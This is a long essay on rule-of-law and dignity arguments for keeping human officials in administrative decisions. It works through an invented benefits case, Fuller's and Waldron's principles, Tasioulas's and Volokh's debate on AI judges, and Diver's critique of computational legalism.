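# Rule-of-law and dignity arguments for keeping human officials in administrative decisions

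## Administrative decisions and what changes when a machine takes them

An administrative decision is a decision by a public body, under legal powers, about a particular person's rights, benefits or duties. For example, a tax office assesses someone's income, a council refuses permission for a house extension, a consulate grants a visa, or a benefits agency stops a payment. For a long time, officials (the people who take or review such decisions) handled nearly all of them. Software now takes some and shapes many more, and lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether this change matters in itself or only when the software gets cases wrong. Those who want to keep human officials appeal mainly to human dignity and to the rule of law, the ideal that governments should exercise power under known, stable, general law and through fair procedures.

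Making general rules is different from making administrative decisions. A ministry's regulation on disability benefits applies to everyone who claims them, while a benefits office's refusal of one person's claim is an administrative decision. American law makes the same distinction. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives), which has governed federal agencies since 1946, defines rule making as the process of "formulating, amending, or repealing a rule" and adjudication as the process that leads to an order, meaning a final disposition of any other matter, including licences. The Council of Europe's *The Administration and You* (2024), a handbook of administrative law, uses "administrative decision" a little more broadly, to include orders and by-laws, but it mainly concerns measures about individuals.

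The handbook leaves out decisions that belong to a judicial function. A judge stands outside a dispute and hears both sides, whereas a benefits agency runs the scheme, holds the file and works through thousands of claims, mostly on paper. Courts can review the agency's decisions afterwards, but often only on narrow grounds. The Supreme Court justice Sales (2025) told government lawyers in *AI and Public Law* that a British court reviewing an agency's decision typically does not reconsider the merits. It considers whether the procedure was fair, whether the agency stayed within its powers and whether the outcome fell inside the range of reasonable responses. Many countries also offer an appeal to a tribunal that can reconsider the merits, but the claimant (the person whom the decision is about) has to know about the appeal and have the strength to pursue it. If she does not appeal, the agency's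 decision stands, even if it was a poor one.

### Rules, standards and discretion

In the narrow sense used by legal theorists, a rule specifies in advance which fact matters, so anyone applying it only has to find that fact. "Report a change of address within 30 days" is an example. A standard, such as "good cause", is a general description that leaves open which facts will meet it until a case arises. Discretion is the legal power to choose among what the Council of Europe calls "several legally admissible solutions". For example, if an agency "may" waive repayment of an overpayment under a statute, it can lawfully waive or demand repayment and has to choose between them.

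Standards and discretion are hard to keep apart in practice. An official deciding whether nursing a relative is good cause is, in principle, looking for a right answer, and an appeal body can rule that she got it wrong. But careful officials will disagree about such a question, and in borderline cases finding the answer looks a lot like choosing one. Rules are easy to apply and to plan around, but they also catch people the drafters never meant to catch.

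Consider an invented case. A woman receives a disability benefit under a regulation that requires her to report a change of address within 30 days and excuses lateness for "good cause". She moves house, reports the move on day 31, and her benefit stops. Everything then depends on facts that the two dates do not contain, and the case has four variants:

- **A.** She was in hospital, and the reporting form has no field for this.
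- **B.** She was nursing a dying parent, and it is unclear whether that is good cause.
- **C.** The reporting rule exists to catch changes of income, and her income never changed.
- **D.** She simply forgot, but without the benefit she will lose her home.

The nearest real scheme, Supplemental Security Income, is more lenient. This US benefit for disabled, blind and elderly people with little money also combines a fixed deadline with an open-ended excuse. The Social Security Administration (SSA) regulation *Penalty period* requires a report within ten days after the end of the month in which the event happened. A late claimant faces a deduction but does not lose the benefit for lateness alone. Under SSA's *Penalty Deductions*, the deduction applies only where the unreported event would itself have reduced, suspended or ended the benefit, so claimant C would face no deduction. Claimant D might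 also avoid one, because good cause in SSA's *No penalty deduction if you have good cause for failure to report* includes a failure that was not wilful, and a person who forgets does not fail "intentionally, knowingly, and purposely". For claimants A and B, SSA's handbook entry *Good Cause Defined* lists serious illness, whether the claimant's own or in her immediate family, as an example of good cause.

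The American drafters had more or less covered all four situations, which shows that better drafting can spare many people from a rigid deadline without an official on the spot to intervene. But somebody still has to establish how ill the claimant was, or whether she knew that she had to report at all, and the handbook entry commits the agency to considering "the circumstances in each case".

### Kinds of software

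People use the word AI for programs that have little in common, and the late report would fare differently under each.

Coded rules are software that applies conditions people wrote in advance. For the late report, such a program subtracts one date from the other, gets 31, compares it with 30 and prints a letter. It can allow for good cause only to the extent that somebody has turned it into fields on a form. An agency could add a box for hospital dates, which would deal with variant A, and more boxes for any other excuses its staff could foresee. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the benefit eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California as examples. These typically failed because programmers had coded rules incorrectly or because the code distorted the policy behind it. Even correct and readable code can have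 effects its owners did not expect. In another example from the paper, a condition that refuses a benefit after six months of continuous unemployment may shut out women on maternity leave, although no line of the program mentions sex.

A machine-learning system is software that derives its decision pattern from data, without a person writing it out. Suppose the agency trains one on ten thousand old late reports and officials' decisions about them. For a new claimant, the system then estimates the probability that an official would have found good cause, and the agency chooses the probability above which it will excuse her. Claimant B's prospects now depend on how past officials treated people with dying parents, whether or not those officials were right. Experts can inspect some of these systems. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a child welfare tool uses a statistical formula to score families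 from 1 to 20, and an auditor can see how much weight each factor has. Other systems are so complex that experts can only test them from outside, by varying the inputs and watching the outputs.

Language models are machine-learning systems that read and write ordinary text. They change variant A considerably, because the claimant no longer needs a field for each fact. She can write "I was in hospital until the 28th", and the model can process the sentence along with the rest of her file. It can also write fluent reasons for the decision, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that these may not reflect what produced the outcome, and that their fluency may lead people to trust them too much. An outside company has usually built the model, so the agency may know little about how it will handle local law. New York City's chatbot for business owners, for example, wrongly advised that employers could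 take a cut of their workers' tips.

An objection to one of these technologies may not apply to another. "Nobody can see how it works" is a fair complaint about an opaque machine-learning system but a poor one about thirty lines of date arithmetic. "It cannot take in anything unexpected" is a fair complaint about the date arithmetic but a poor one about the machine-learning system. Researchers also overlook these differences. In a sample of widely cited papers on AI in government, Rystrøm and colleagues found that 31 percent motivated their work with a different kind of system from the one they studied, and 41 percent drew conclusions broader than that system could support.

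### How much an official still does

Any of these programs can play a larger or smaller part in the final decision. The Council of Europe separates partially automated decisions from fully automated ones, but "partially" covers two rather different ways of working. An official may use software to gather documents and flag oddities, then work through the case herself, or the software may produce the outcome and the official may sign it off.

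Most American agencies that discuss their tools publicly describe them as assisting staff. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that in food assistance, which reaches roughly 36 million people, Michigan uses a program that flags likely errors before staff approve a case, and Nevada uses one that ranks possible errors by risk. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses automated tools to support the staff who decide claims for disability compensation, a program that paid over $195 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to Thomas (2026) in *VA Disability Benefits*. Britain's Home Office has tried tools that summarise asylum interviews for caseworkers.

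A tool that only assists an official can still influence the decision. Michigan's officials stress that the eligibility specialist remains responsible for every case, but they have not disclosed how often the program flags one wrongly. The state also has a financial reason to care more about some mistakes than others. Under a new federal law, most states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay part of the cost of food benefits. One of Blake's interviewees pointed out that the main error rate does not count eligible people whom the state wrongly turned away. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), VA employees say that a tool for speeding up the review of claims makes mistakes that can delay benefits or cause them to be denied.

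With sign-off, the official formally makes the decision, but whether she actually does depends on what she looks at. In the case of the late report, her screen shows two dates, the word "stop" and a button to confirm. It doesn't show the hospital stay. She could telephone the claimant, but she has sixty more cases that afternoon and the arithmetic is correct. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny automation bias. It makes the line between assistance and sign-off hard to enforce, because an official who always follows the machine's flag is no longer deciding, even if deciding is her job.

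An automated decision, in the strict sense, is an administrative decision whose outcome software fixes without an official considering the individual case. One of the clearest current examples is the software that the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses to decide claims for monthly payments to survivors of veterans whose deaths resulted from their service. The software extracts data from scanned death certificates and application forms and applies coded rules. If a claim meets all the rules, the software can grant the benefit, authorise the payment and generate the letter with no human involvement. Otherwise, the claim goes to staff. In *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), the department's inspector general examined a year of these grants, about 8,100 in total. The inspector general found that the evidence supported most of the grants and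 that at least 2 percent led to improper payments, but that nearly all the decisions or letters had some legal or procedural defect. Many omitted the findings in the survivor's favour, which the law requires the department to state and which bind later decision-makers.

FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that in July 2026 a VA official assured Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim. That is compatible with the inspector general's findings, because payments to survivors are a separate program. It shows how much a general assurance about "a human in the loop" depends on which decisions the speaker has in mind. The software in the survivors' program can also only grant claims, and those it cannot grant go to an official, who may refuse them. In the invented case, the machine takes away a woman's benefit, and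 most of the worry about automated decisions concerns losses like hers.

Some of that worry comes from experience. Critics most often cite Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, but the United States has had failures too. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over software that set disabled people's hours of home care, told Axios (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026) that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked.

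Better software might have prevented all of these. The arguments for keeping an official are meant to hold even where the software works as intended, and they rest on four things an official can do. She can listen, and so learn about the hospital stay that the form had no room for. She can judge whether a dying parent is good cause, or whether a rule aimed at income should apply to a claimant whose income stayed the same. She can show mercy to the woman who forgot, treating her more leniently than the rules allow or the woman deserves, out of concern for her. And in every variant she can answer for the decision, because the claimant can ask her to justify it and she can take responsibility for it. The Council of Europe says that "Machines as such cannot be held accountable".

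The main reply is that this official is an ideal, and the one the claimant actually meets may be tired, hurried or prejudiced. Sales counts the loss of responsiveness to individual circumstances among the risks of automation, but also sets out the case for automation. No official in a mass system such as immigration or welfare can check her reasoning against every past decision, and people decide on whim, sometimes without noticing. Software can apply the same test to everyone, provided neither its designers nor its data have made it biased. Two claimants may both have spent the month in hospital, yet one may get an official who reads her letter and the other an official who does not. On this view, the state owes each of them a good decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

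## Whether the rule of law concerns outcomes or the way of deciding

If the state owes a claimant only a good decision, the rule of law seems to be an argument for machines. An official's job is to apply the law as it stands, and a program might do that more faithfully. Whether this argument holds depends on what the rule of law requires, and legal philosophers disagree about that.

At its simplest, the rule of law means that people in public authority have only the powers that law gives them (Law & Liberty, *Thinking About the Rule of Law*). In *Faces of the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Waldron (2023) separates this idea from the idea that a state should govern through rules that people can know in advance and plan around. An agency could stay within its powers and still make planning impossible, for example by changing its reporting deadline every month.

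The dispute about machines mostly concerns the manner of governing, and philosophers usually start from a list by Lon Fuller, an American legal theorist of the 1960s. Fuller told a fable about King Rex, a ruler who keeps failing to make law, and drew eight principles from the failures:

1. Law consists of general rules, so the 30-day deadline applies to everyone who receives the benefit.
2. The state publishes its rules.
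3. Rules apply to future conduct and do not reach back to punish what people have already done.
4. Rules are clear enough to follow.
5. Rules do not contradict each other.
6. Rules ask only what people can do. A deadline that runs out while a claimant lies unconscious in hospital comes close to breaking this one.
7. Rules stay reasonably stable.
8. Officials act in accordance with the law as announced. Fuller called this congruence.

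Fuller thought congruence was the most complex of the eight because so many things can damage it. His examples include mistaken interpretation, bribery, prejudice, indifference, stupidity and the drive for personal power. A machine would not have several of these failings, or would have them in a different form.

### Thin, thick and procedural conceptions

Philosophers call a conception of the rule of law thin if, like Fuller's, it contains only requirements of form and procedure, and thick if it adds substantive goods such as democracy or human rights. The British judge Tom Bingham held a very thick conception that included nearly everything that makes a legal system good. On a thin conception, an oppressive law can satisfy the rule of law, and Waldron suggests that this happened under apartheid.

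The philosopher Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, prefers the thin conception. He argues that if "the rule of law" just meant justice or legitimacy, it would be a second name for something that already has one. The thin conception also gives machines their best chance of satisfying the rule of law, since their supporters promise consistency in following rules. Machines that fall short on that would also fail a conception with more requirements.

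Waldron, in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, argues that his colleagues have neglected procedure. People who campaign for the rule of law seldom ask for clearer or more stable rules. Protesters in Pakistan opposed a government that had tried to sack many judges, and advocates for the detainees at Guantánamo Bay wanted hearings. Waldron therefore adds a list of procedural requirements to Fuller's principles, for any case in which a government imposes a penalty, stigma or serious loss on someone. It includes an impartial tribunal that acts on evidence and argument, a lawyer, the chance to present evidence and to argue about what the law means, reasons that respond to those arguments, and an appeal. Waldron points out that nearly all of Fuller's principles concern the form of rules and that only congruence comes close to procedure, although Fuller described them as procedural.

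Waldron makes a similar complaint about the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart identified courts by what they produce, which is authoritative rulings on whether someone has broken a rule. A tribunal that refused to hear the accused would fit that description.

Losing a disability benefit is a serious loss, so the woman who reported her move on day 31 seems to have a claim to Waldron's procedures. However, his list barely specifies what sort of thing must make the decision. A program that took in her evidence and arguments, and gave reasons that responded to them, would satisfy much of the list, at least on paper. The list does require a legally trained judicial officer who is independent of the rest of government, but most benefits officials don't meet that requirement either. Waldron gives good grounds for thinking that a correct decision can still violate the rule of law if nobody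 let the claimant speak, but this leaves open whether a human has to listen.

### The argument from outcomes

The case for machines starts from congruence, the match between the law as announced and the law as applied. People plan around the announced law, so it matters to them that the agency applies it. Officials often fail to do so, and they decide like cases differently, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and his co-authors call noise. If a machine applies the law correctly more often than officials do, more people get the decisions the law entitles them to. On this view, the machine's inner workings matter only insofar as they affect the results.

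Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, calls this "outcome-thinking". He thinks it is a fallacy to assume that machines can do people's work only by copying how people do it. Court backlogs give his argument some urgency. Tasioulas mentions 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil, and the virtues of a careful judge don't help someone whose case never reaches a judge. More recently, in the American Arbitration Association's *Systems vs. Mindsets*, Susskind sets aside the question of whether AI will replace judges and asks instead whether governments or markets will create alternatives whose outcomes are faster, cheaper and more trusted than those of courts.

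In *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Volokh (2019) proposes a test of whether a machine is good enough, the Modified John Henry Test, named after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human performers carry out the same ten tasks, and a panel of ten experts evaluates the results without knowing which are the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. For judging, the tasks are judicial opinions and the criterion is persuasion. An opinion must convince the experts that its result is right, not just impress them with its craft. Volokh asks how anyone whom the machine keeps convincing could still call it a bad judge.

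Volokh anticipates the objection that a machine does not really follow rules. He compares two hypothetical programs, Judge Hal and Judge Robby. Hal contains the rules of law and instructions for applying them. Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the precedents, which is nothing like what lawyers mean by following rules. If the panel finds Robby's opinions more consistent with the law than Hal's, Volokh prefers Robby. He likewise values a human judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to fair and sound results. He also notes that busy human judges often issue one-line decisions, whereas people would expect a written justification from a machine every time.

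The argument has force in the case of the late report. Suppose an official overlooks claimant A's hospital stay and stops her benefit, while a language model would have excused her. It would be odd to tell her that the official served the rule of law better because a person made the mistake. But the case also shows that accuracy requires applying the whole regulation. Coded rules with no input for good cause apply only half of it, so they fail on congruence, however consistent they are.

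### How machines have done so far

In a chapter that grew out of a 2021 lecture, Tasioulas wrote that no existing tool had passed anything like Volokh's test. That claim is much harder to make now. Posner and Saran (2026) report in *Judge AI* that OpenAI's GPT-4o, already an old model, applied precedent correctly in a simulated appeal borrowed from an experiment on federal judges. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs from a case he had argued in the US Supreme Court and had it answer the justices' actual questions. According to Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Claude sometimes missed the point of a question, but many of its answers sounded plausible, and Unikowsky concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average advocate there. Unikowsky's experiment tested advocacy rather than judging, and Volokh expects programs to prove themselves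 as lawyers and assistants before they become judges.

The closest study to Volokh's blind contest is *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen contract-law professors wrote answers to the kind of questions students bring to office hours. They then compared 2,918 anonymous pairs of answers, choosing from each the one they would rather give to a student. They preferred the answers of two Google systems to those of their colleagues about 75 percent of the time. They flagged 12 percent of the human answers as harmful to learning, and under 4 percent of the AI answers. The AI systems' lead was almost as large on hypothetical cases, where the answer has to apply the law to new facts. Sarath Sanga, a co-author, says in Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026) that the team was testing for the "latent professional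 standard that lawyers use to evaluate each other's arguments". That is close to what Volokh had in mind. But a judicial opinion, unlike a short answer for a first-year student, has to deal with a record and two opposing parties, and choosing the better teaching answer is not the same as believing that a judgment is correct.

The results were worse where examiners looked at full judgments. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 reached up to 88.4 percent accuracy with retrieved documents, but the examining committee found "cardinal errors" in the models' judgments and put the accuracy of their legal reasoning below 40 percent. Some of these judgments would have looked professional to a layperson. The models were weaker than those of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence of what the best systems can do now. Performance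 also seems to depend on the legal system. For *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a legal expert and two students checked a sample of answers from 15 models and thought that a practising lawyer would find 41.8 percent of them useful.

Part of the difficulty is that Volokh's test needs a panel whose verdict is meaningful, and lawyers do not always agree on what good legal reasoning looks like. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people graded models' analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their agreement on how comprehensive the analyses were was 0.09, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The American professors agreed with one another much more, so the problem may be worse for some tasks than for others.

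An AI judge that argues persuasively may also be too easily swayed by a skilled advocate. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, describes an experiment in which AI advocates of varying quality argued real appeals that had divided the judges who heard them, and 20 AI models or set-ups decided the cases. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so the merits could not explain why one advocate consistently won more often. The stronger advocate typically won between 58 and 71 percent of the time, and with some AI judges the strongest beat the weakest in nine cases out of ten. Nobody has run the experiment on human judges, who may be no better. Still, the results are awkward for Volokh, whose AI judge would construct the best argument for each side and then choose the most persuasive. Such a judge could put claimants who write their own letters at a disadvantage, because they are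 usually the weaker advocates.

Automated decisions should be consistent, and those made by coded rules are, but those made by language models may not be. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* reports that Carissa Chen put 100 historical questions of legal interpretation to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries, and found the answers arbitrary and inconsistent over time.

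None of these studies fully matches Volokh's contest, which requires full opinions, average judges as competitors and a blind panel that says whether it believes the result. Still, given the professors' study, it would be rash to base a case for human officials on the expectation that machines will fail that contest. Volokh expected AI judging to start in private arbitration, and Suttle reports that the American Arbitration Association launched a service in 2026 in which the AI leads and a human reviews and validates its output.

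### Tasioulas's reply

Tasioulas's main argument would hold even if a machine reached lawful results as often as a judge, though he also has doubts about machines' reliability. He introduces the argument with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. Slave doctors, who mostly treat slaves, rush from patient to patient and prescribe by trial and error, without explaining anything or listening to anyone. A free doctor involves the patient in his own cure. He investigates the illness, learns from the patient and his friends, teaches the patient what he can, and prescribes nothing until the patient consents. Tasioulas compares the slave doctor's trial and error to machine learning from a large store of data.

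The image is a good one, but the free doctor is better partly because he gets better results, since he finds out more and his patient cooperates. The slave doctor is also human, and an official with sixty more files to get through and a button to confirm treats claimants much as he treated slaves. Tasioulas answers that a human who decides this way is failing to do something that she could do and a machine cannot. His argument for this has four steps.

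Tasioulas begins with the purpose of the rule of law, whose requirements he thinks serve above all rational autonomy, the capacity to step back from one's desires and habits, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on the result. A person can count the law among her reasons only if it is public, clear and stable, and there is little point in doing so if officials then apply something else. This purpose explains Fuller's list well, but so does the view of the economist F. A. Hayek, who valued the same features because they make government predictable and so protect liberty. A machine can be predictable too. Even if Tasioulas is right about the purpose, his argument so far gives no reason to prefer a human decider. A claimant who arranged her affairs around a 30-day rule needs the agency to apply that rule, and her plans succeed equally well whether a person or a program applies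 it.

Much of the argument therefore depends on the distinction between conforming to a rule and complying with it. A decision conforms to a rule if the result is the one the rule requires, and a decider complies with the rule if the rule guides her to that result. Suppose an official stops claimant D's benefit because he dislikes her surname. The regulation happens to require the same result, because she forgot to report and has no good cause, so he conforms without complying. Tasioulas's example is Lex Machina, a system that apparently predicts the outcome of American patent cases better than patent lawyers can, using data such as the names of the judges and law firms and the value of the claims. If a court let it decide cases, many of the decisions might match the law, but the law would have played no part in them.

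A claimant who gets the correct result may still have reason to care how it was reached. One reason is that the official who decides by surname will get somebody else's case wrong. Tasioulas says that a decision should be robustly grounded in the law and not merely coincide with it. But this is a concern about future results, and Volokh could address it by testing the program on more cases, including more unusual ones. The deeper claim is that people have an interest in having the law itself settle their cases, even if another method would always give the same results. Many people would feel wronged if they learned that an official had decided their case by surname, even if the outcome was correct. Part of that feeling probably comes from the official's contempt, though, and a program that weighs the names of law firms has no contempt for anyone. The remaining objection to such a program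 seems real but fairly weak.

The distinction also applies less well to coded rules. When a program checks a legal deadline with a few lines of date arithmetic, the deadline itself determines the result, and changing 30 to 40 in the code changes the decisions. Tasioulas allows that such programs might overcome his worries about explanation. He relies instead on the third step of his argument, that full respect for a person who reasons calls for a decider who also reasons. He argues that a human judge can answer for her decision because she commits herself to the law, to applying it faithfully and to this particular result as the lawful one. A machine, in his view, cannot stand back and consider whether to make any of these commitments.

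The argument depends mostly on this step, which is open to challenge. The writers of a clear official leaflet show respect for its readers by taking trouble over them, and nobody minds that the leaflet does not think. Perhaps the makers of a carefully built program could show respect through it in the same way. Tasioulas replies that being responsible for a system's design is different from taking responsibility for a decision about a particular person. He also observes that people want to choose their own partner, even if a wise parent would choose better. This shows that how a decision is reached can matter, but the example concerns the autonomy of the person choosing, and a claimant does not decide her own case whether an official or a program decides it.

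Language models cast doubt on some of what Tasioulas says about machines. He had in mind systems that find statistical patterns and output a classification, with nothing inside that a lawyer would recognise as a legal consideration. A language model can discuss whether claimant B had good cause, even if that discussion is not what produced its decision. Exam results and blind comparisons are hardly relevant to whether a machine can make a commitment. Tasioulas supports his claim that machines lack rational autonomy with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's picture of a machine that pursues whatever goal people give it, even making paper clips endlessly. Models that can write at length about which goals are worth having fit that picture less well. Someone who accepts Volokh's slogan, "Rule-following is as rule-following does", may say the same of reasoning. Tasioulas would answer that producing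 the words of a commitment is not making one, and the disagreement is then more about the nature of minds than about law.

The last step is reciprocity, which arises when officials guide their decisions by the same public standards that citizens use to guide their conduct. Each side then exercises its reason and recognises that the other is doing so too. For Tasioulas, the clearest example is a trial, where the parties argue that they kept the law and the judge's reasons show that she has weighed their arguments. He thinks this relation is valuable in itself, even when the judge gets the law wrong, although grossly unjust laws or persistent error can destroy its value. It partly depends on membership of a shared political community, but he also describes a wider form that holds between people simply as human beings, and this includes a foreigner applying for a visa.

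Critics may object that he compares real machines with ideal judges. He replies that human judges could at least reach the ideal, and that it is right to hope they will. He concludes that replacing judges would sacrifice something of value, and that governments have to weigh that loss against gains in accuracy, speed and cost for each kind of decision.

### From appeal courts to benefits offices

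Tasioulas confines his argument to appellate judges, who apply the law to a given set of facts. In a benefits office, the facts themselves are usually in doubt, such as how ill the claimant was or when she posted the form. Volokh's persuasion test is similarly limited to questions of law and its application, and he proposes a different test for finding facts. Both arguments are therefore strongest on questions that benefits staff face less often.

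There are still good reasons to extend the argument. Fuller's congruence applies to officials in general, and a claimant who never appeals will meet the law only as the agency applies it. Waldron wants the rule of law to reach every part of a government's dealings with people. But he also quotes Fuller's warning that lawyers like to turn every function of government into a court hearing, and that hearings are poorly suited to allocating economic resources. Fuller was thinking of agencies that help to manage an economy, so his warning applies only in part to deciding whether one woman had good cause for a late form. It is still a fair reason not to hold a trial over every missed deadline. Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams, in *The Rule of Law and Automation of Government Decision-Making*, studied automated decisions in several countries, including decisions about social security, and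 concluded that automation can both enhance and detract from rule-of-law values.

What a claimant gains or loses from having an official differs across the four variants of the late report. Once the agency knows about claimant A's hospital stay, there is little left to reason about, and an accurate program would serve her as well as an official and probably faster. The cases of claimants B and C turn on judgment, and each woman can argue her side. That is a small version of the exchange Tasioulas values, and it gives her a reason to want an official, provided the official has time to read her letter and the power to act on it. Claimant D gains little from having an official, because the regulation makes no exception for forgetting and an official who follows it faithfully will stop her benefit.

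## Computational legalism

Congruence requires officials to apply the law as announced, and it is easy to conclude from this that they should apply it without question. Legal philosophers call that attitude legalism. A legalist follows rules without asking what they are for or whether they are legitimate. In *Digisprudence*, Diver (2022), a legal theorist and former web developer, argues that software imposes legalism on the people it governs, whatever its makers believe. He calls the result computational legalism, and much of his book is about how designers could build software differently.

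### Legalism and legality

Diver objects to a strong form of legalism, under which the only question about a rule is whether the right body made it by the right procedure. If it did, citizens are to obey the rule and officials are to apply it, and any argument about its content belongs to politics. The legal philosopher Zenon Bańkowski summarized the instruction to citizens as "don't think about it".

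Legality also takes rules seriously, but as part of a two-way relationship between government and citizens. In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, Diver writes that under legality citizens have a role, however distant, in making the rules and in how officials apply them. They can interpret a rule, argue about it and demand a justification. A government that issues valid commands but gives people no way to challenge them has rule by law, which on this view falls short of the rule of law.

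Most cases need no reflection. A claimant who reports her move on day 12, for example, has met the deadline, whatever its purpose. Bańkowski and his co-author Burkhard Schafer accept that people should sometimes follow a rule like automata. Legality matters in the unusual cases, where someone should stop and think and must be able to do so.

### How code closes the gap between rule and enforcement

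A written rule depends on people to interpret it and act on it. Someone has to find the rule, work out what it means for their situation and decide whether to follow it. If they don't follow it, an official has to interpret the rule before enforcing it, and a court may then interpret it again. Diver calls this room for interpretation the hermeneutic gap. People use it to argue for a better reading, to ask for an exception or to disobey. In an account for COHUBICOL, a European research project on computational law, Diver notes that some of this room exists even in the most tyrannical state.

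Code closes the gap between stating a rule and carrying it out, because the same text does both. Diver quotes the sociologist Bruno Latour, who described a programming language as a text "that is at once words and actions".

Bańkowski's example is a library that lends ebooks. Its old rules required borrowers to fill in a form for each book, return books on time and stay within a limit, and barred anyone with an overdue book from borrowing more. In the automated library, a swipe card identifies the borrower, so no forms are needed. Each ebook deletes itself on the due date, so nobody can return one late. The rules used to be instructions to borrowers, and now they just describe how the system behaves. A librarian might have given more time to a student who fell ill during exams, but the program deletes the book unless a designer thought of sick students in advance.

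Designers can leave the gap partly open. A speed camera photographs every car above the limit, but if a person checks the photographs, she can see that one of the cars was an ambulance and cancel the penalty. Diver points out that nothing technical prevents a fully automatic system, so the person is there because somebody chose to include her.

Nobody made that choice for claimant A, who was in hospital. On a paper form, she could have written "I was in hospital" in the margin, where a clerk could at least have seen it. The online form has no field for the hospital stay, so the regulation's excuse for good cause no longer applies in practice, although nobody repealed it. The record is also incomplete, so an official who opens the file later will find a late report and no excuse.

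Diver's own examples are often a little different, and tend to involve commercial software that determines what its users can do at all, such as an app that offers only a set palette of colours. The benefits program doesn't prevent anyone from reporting late. It stops the official from interpreting the rule, but the claimant can still interpret it, except on the form, where the program also limits what she can say.

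### The features of computational legalism

Diver calls the reliance on strict rules "ruleishness", a term from the law professor James Grimmelmann. A ruleish program acts whenever its conditions hold, even if the result is unfortunate. Under a 30-day deadline, it treats a report filed on day 31 the same as one filed on day 300. It responds only to facts that its designer chose to represent. Hart wrote that lawmakers could provide for every possibility in advance if the world had a finite number of features and they knew them all, but "Plainly this world is not our world". Diver objects that code treats our world as if it were.

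A rigid clerk also applies strict rules, so ruleishness alone would not make software worse than a bad office. Diver thinks five further features make it worse. One is opacity. People governed by a program usually can't see what it does, who wrote it or what it is for. Claimant A learns from her letter that she reported late, but not that the program can't consider an excuse. Another is immediacy. Code takes effect at once, so her benefit can stop overnight, before anyone has time to notice that something is wrong.

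Immutability is the tendency of code to stay as it is, for technical or economic reasons. An agency might know about the missing field for two years and still not pay to add it. Users also tend to treat a program's default settings as fixed. Pervasiveness means that a program affects many people, each of whom is subject to many other programs. A program that omits "good cause" repeats the error in every file it handles, while a clerk who misreads the term affects only her own files.

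The last feature is private production. Diver's argument needs some adjusting here because he writes mostly about companies, which make rules for millions of users without any of the procedures that bind a parliament. A benefits agency is a public body applying a public regulation, but it may hire a contractor to turn the regulation into code, and that step can escape the usual checks. An American agency that wants to amend a regulation normally has to publish the proposal and invite comments, whereas a contractor who leaves out a field changes the rule in practice without the public ever hearing about it.

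### Why contesting a decision might depend on text

Mireille Hildebrandt, the legal philosopher who led COHUBICOL, distinguishes three kinds of law by the technology that carries them. Text-driven law consists of statutes, regulations and judgments in ordinary language, code-driven law consists of legal norms in the form of computer code, and data-driven law relies on machine-learning systems. The title of one of her essays includes the phrase "freezing the future and scaling the past". "Freezing the future" fits code, which fixes the outcome of cases that haven't happened yet, and "scaling the past" fits machine learning, which extends old decisions to new people.

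Hildebrandt argues that legal protection depends on text. Writers and readers can't be sure they understand a text the same way, so the meaning of a legal rule always leaves some latitude. For Hildebrandt, this latitude allows people to contest a decision, because two sides can read the same words, disagree and ask a court to choose. Many programmers see it as a defect. Claimant B, who was nursing a dying parent, can quote "good cause" back at the agency and argue that her situation falls under it. She can't have that argument with a line of code that compares two numbers, or with a machine-learning system that puts her chance of being excused at 34 percent, since a percentage has no wording to interpret.

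She can still object that the code or the percentage gets the law wrong, but that objection relies on the text of the regulation. Her position is reasonably safe as long as the text remains the law and the software only applies it. Hildebrandt (2023) guesses that most Western jurisdictions are keeping to this arrangement, while China has given legal effect to some computational technologies. But software can displace a text even when the software has no official status. Diver gives the example of a benefits calculator whose answer people treat as legally accurate even when it isn't.

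Hildebrandt's claim that contestability depends on text may put too much weight on writing. People argued about unwritten customs long before there were statutes. They needed a rule in ordinary language whose meaning neither side fully controlled. Writing such a rule down helps a claimant who is arguing with an agency, because both sides can point to the text, but this supports a narrower claim than Hildebrandt's.

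### Diver's remedies

Diver wants designers to deal with these problems before they release a program, and he thinks code that fails basic standards of legitimacy "should not be released". The standards take the form of affordances, a term from design theory for what an object lets its users do. A door handle, for example, lets people pull the door.

Diver pairs each of the main features with an affordance that counters it. Choice counters ruleishness by letting users depart from the path the designer set. Transparency counters opacity and covers where the code came from, what it is for and how it works. Delay counters immediacy, and oversight counters immutability. Diver ranks contestability above all of these, and it includes giving courts the means to examine a program as evidence. His book discusses Britain's Post Office scandal, in which prosecutors relied on the faulty Horizon accounting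 system to convict hundreds of people who ran local branches. The accused could not show that the software was at fault, and courts tended to trust the software.

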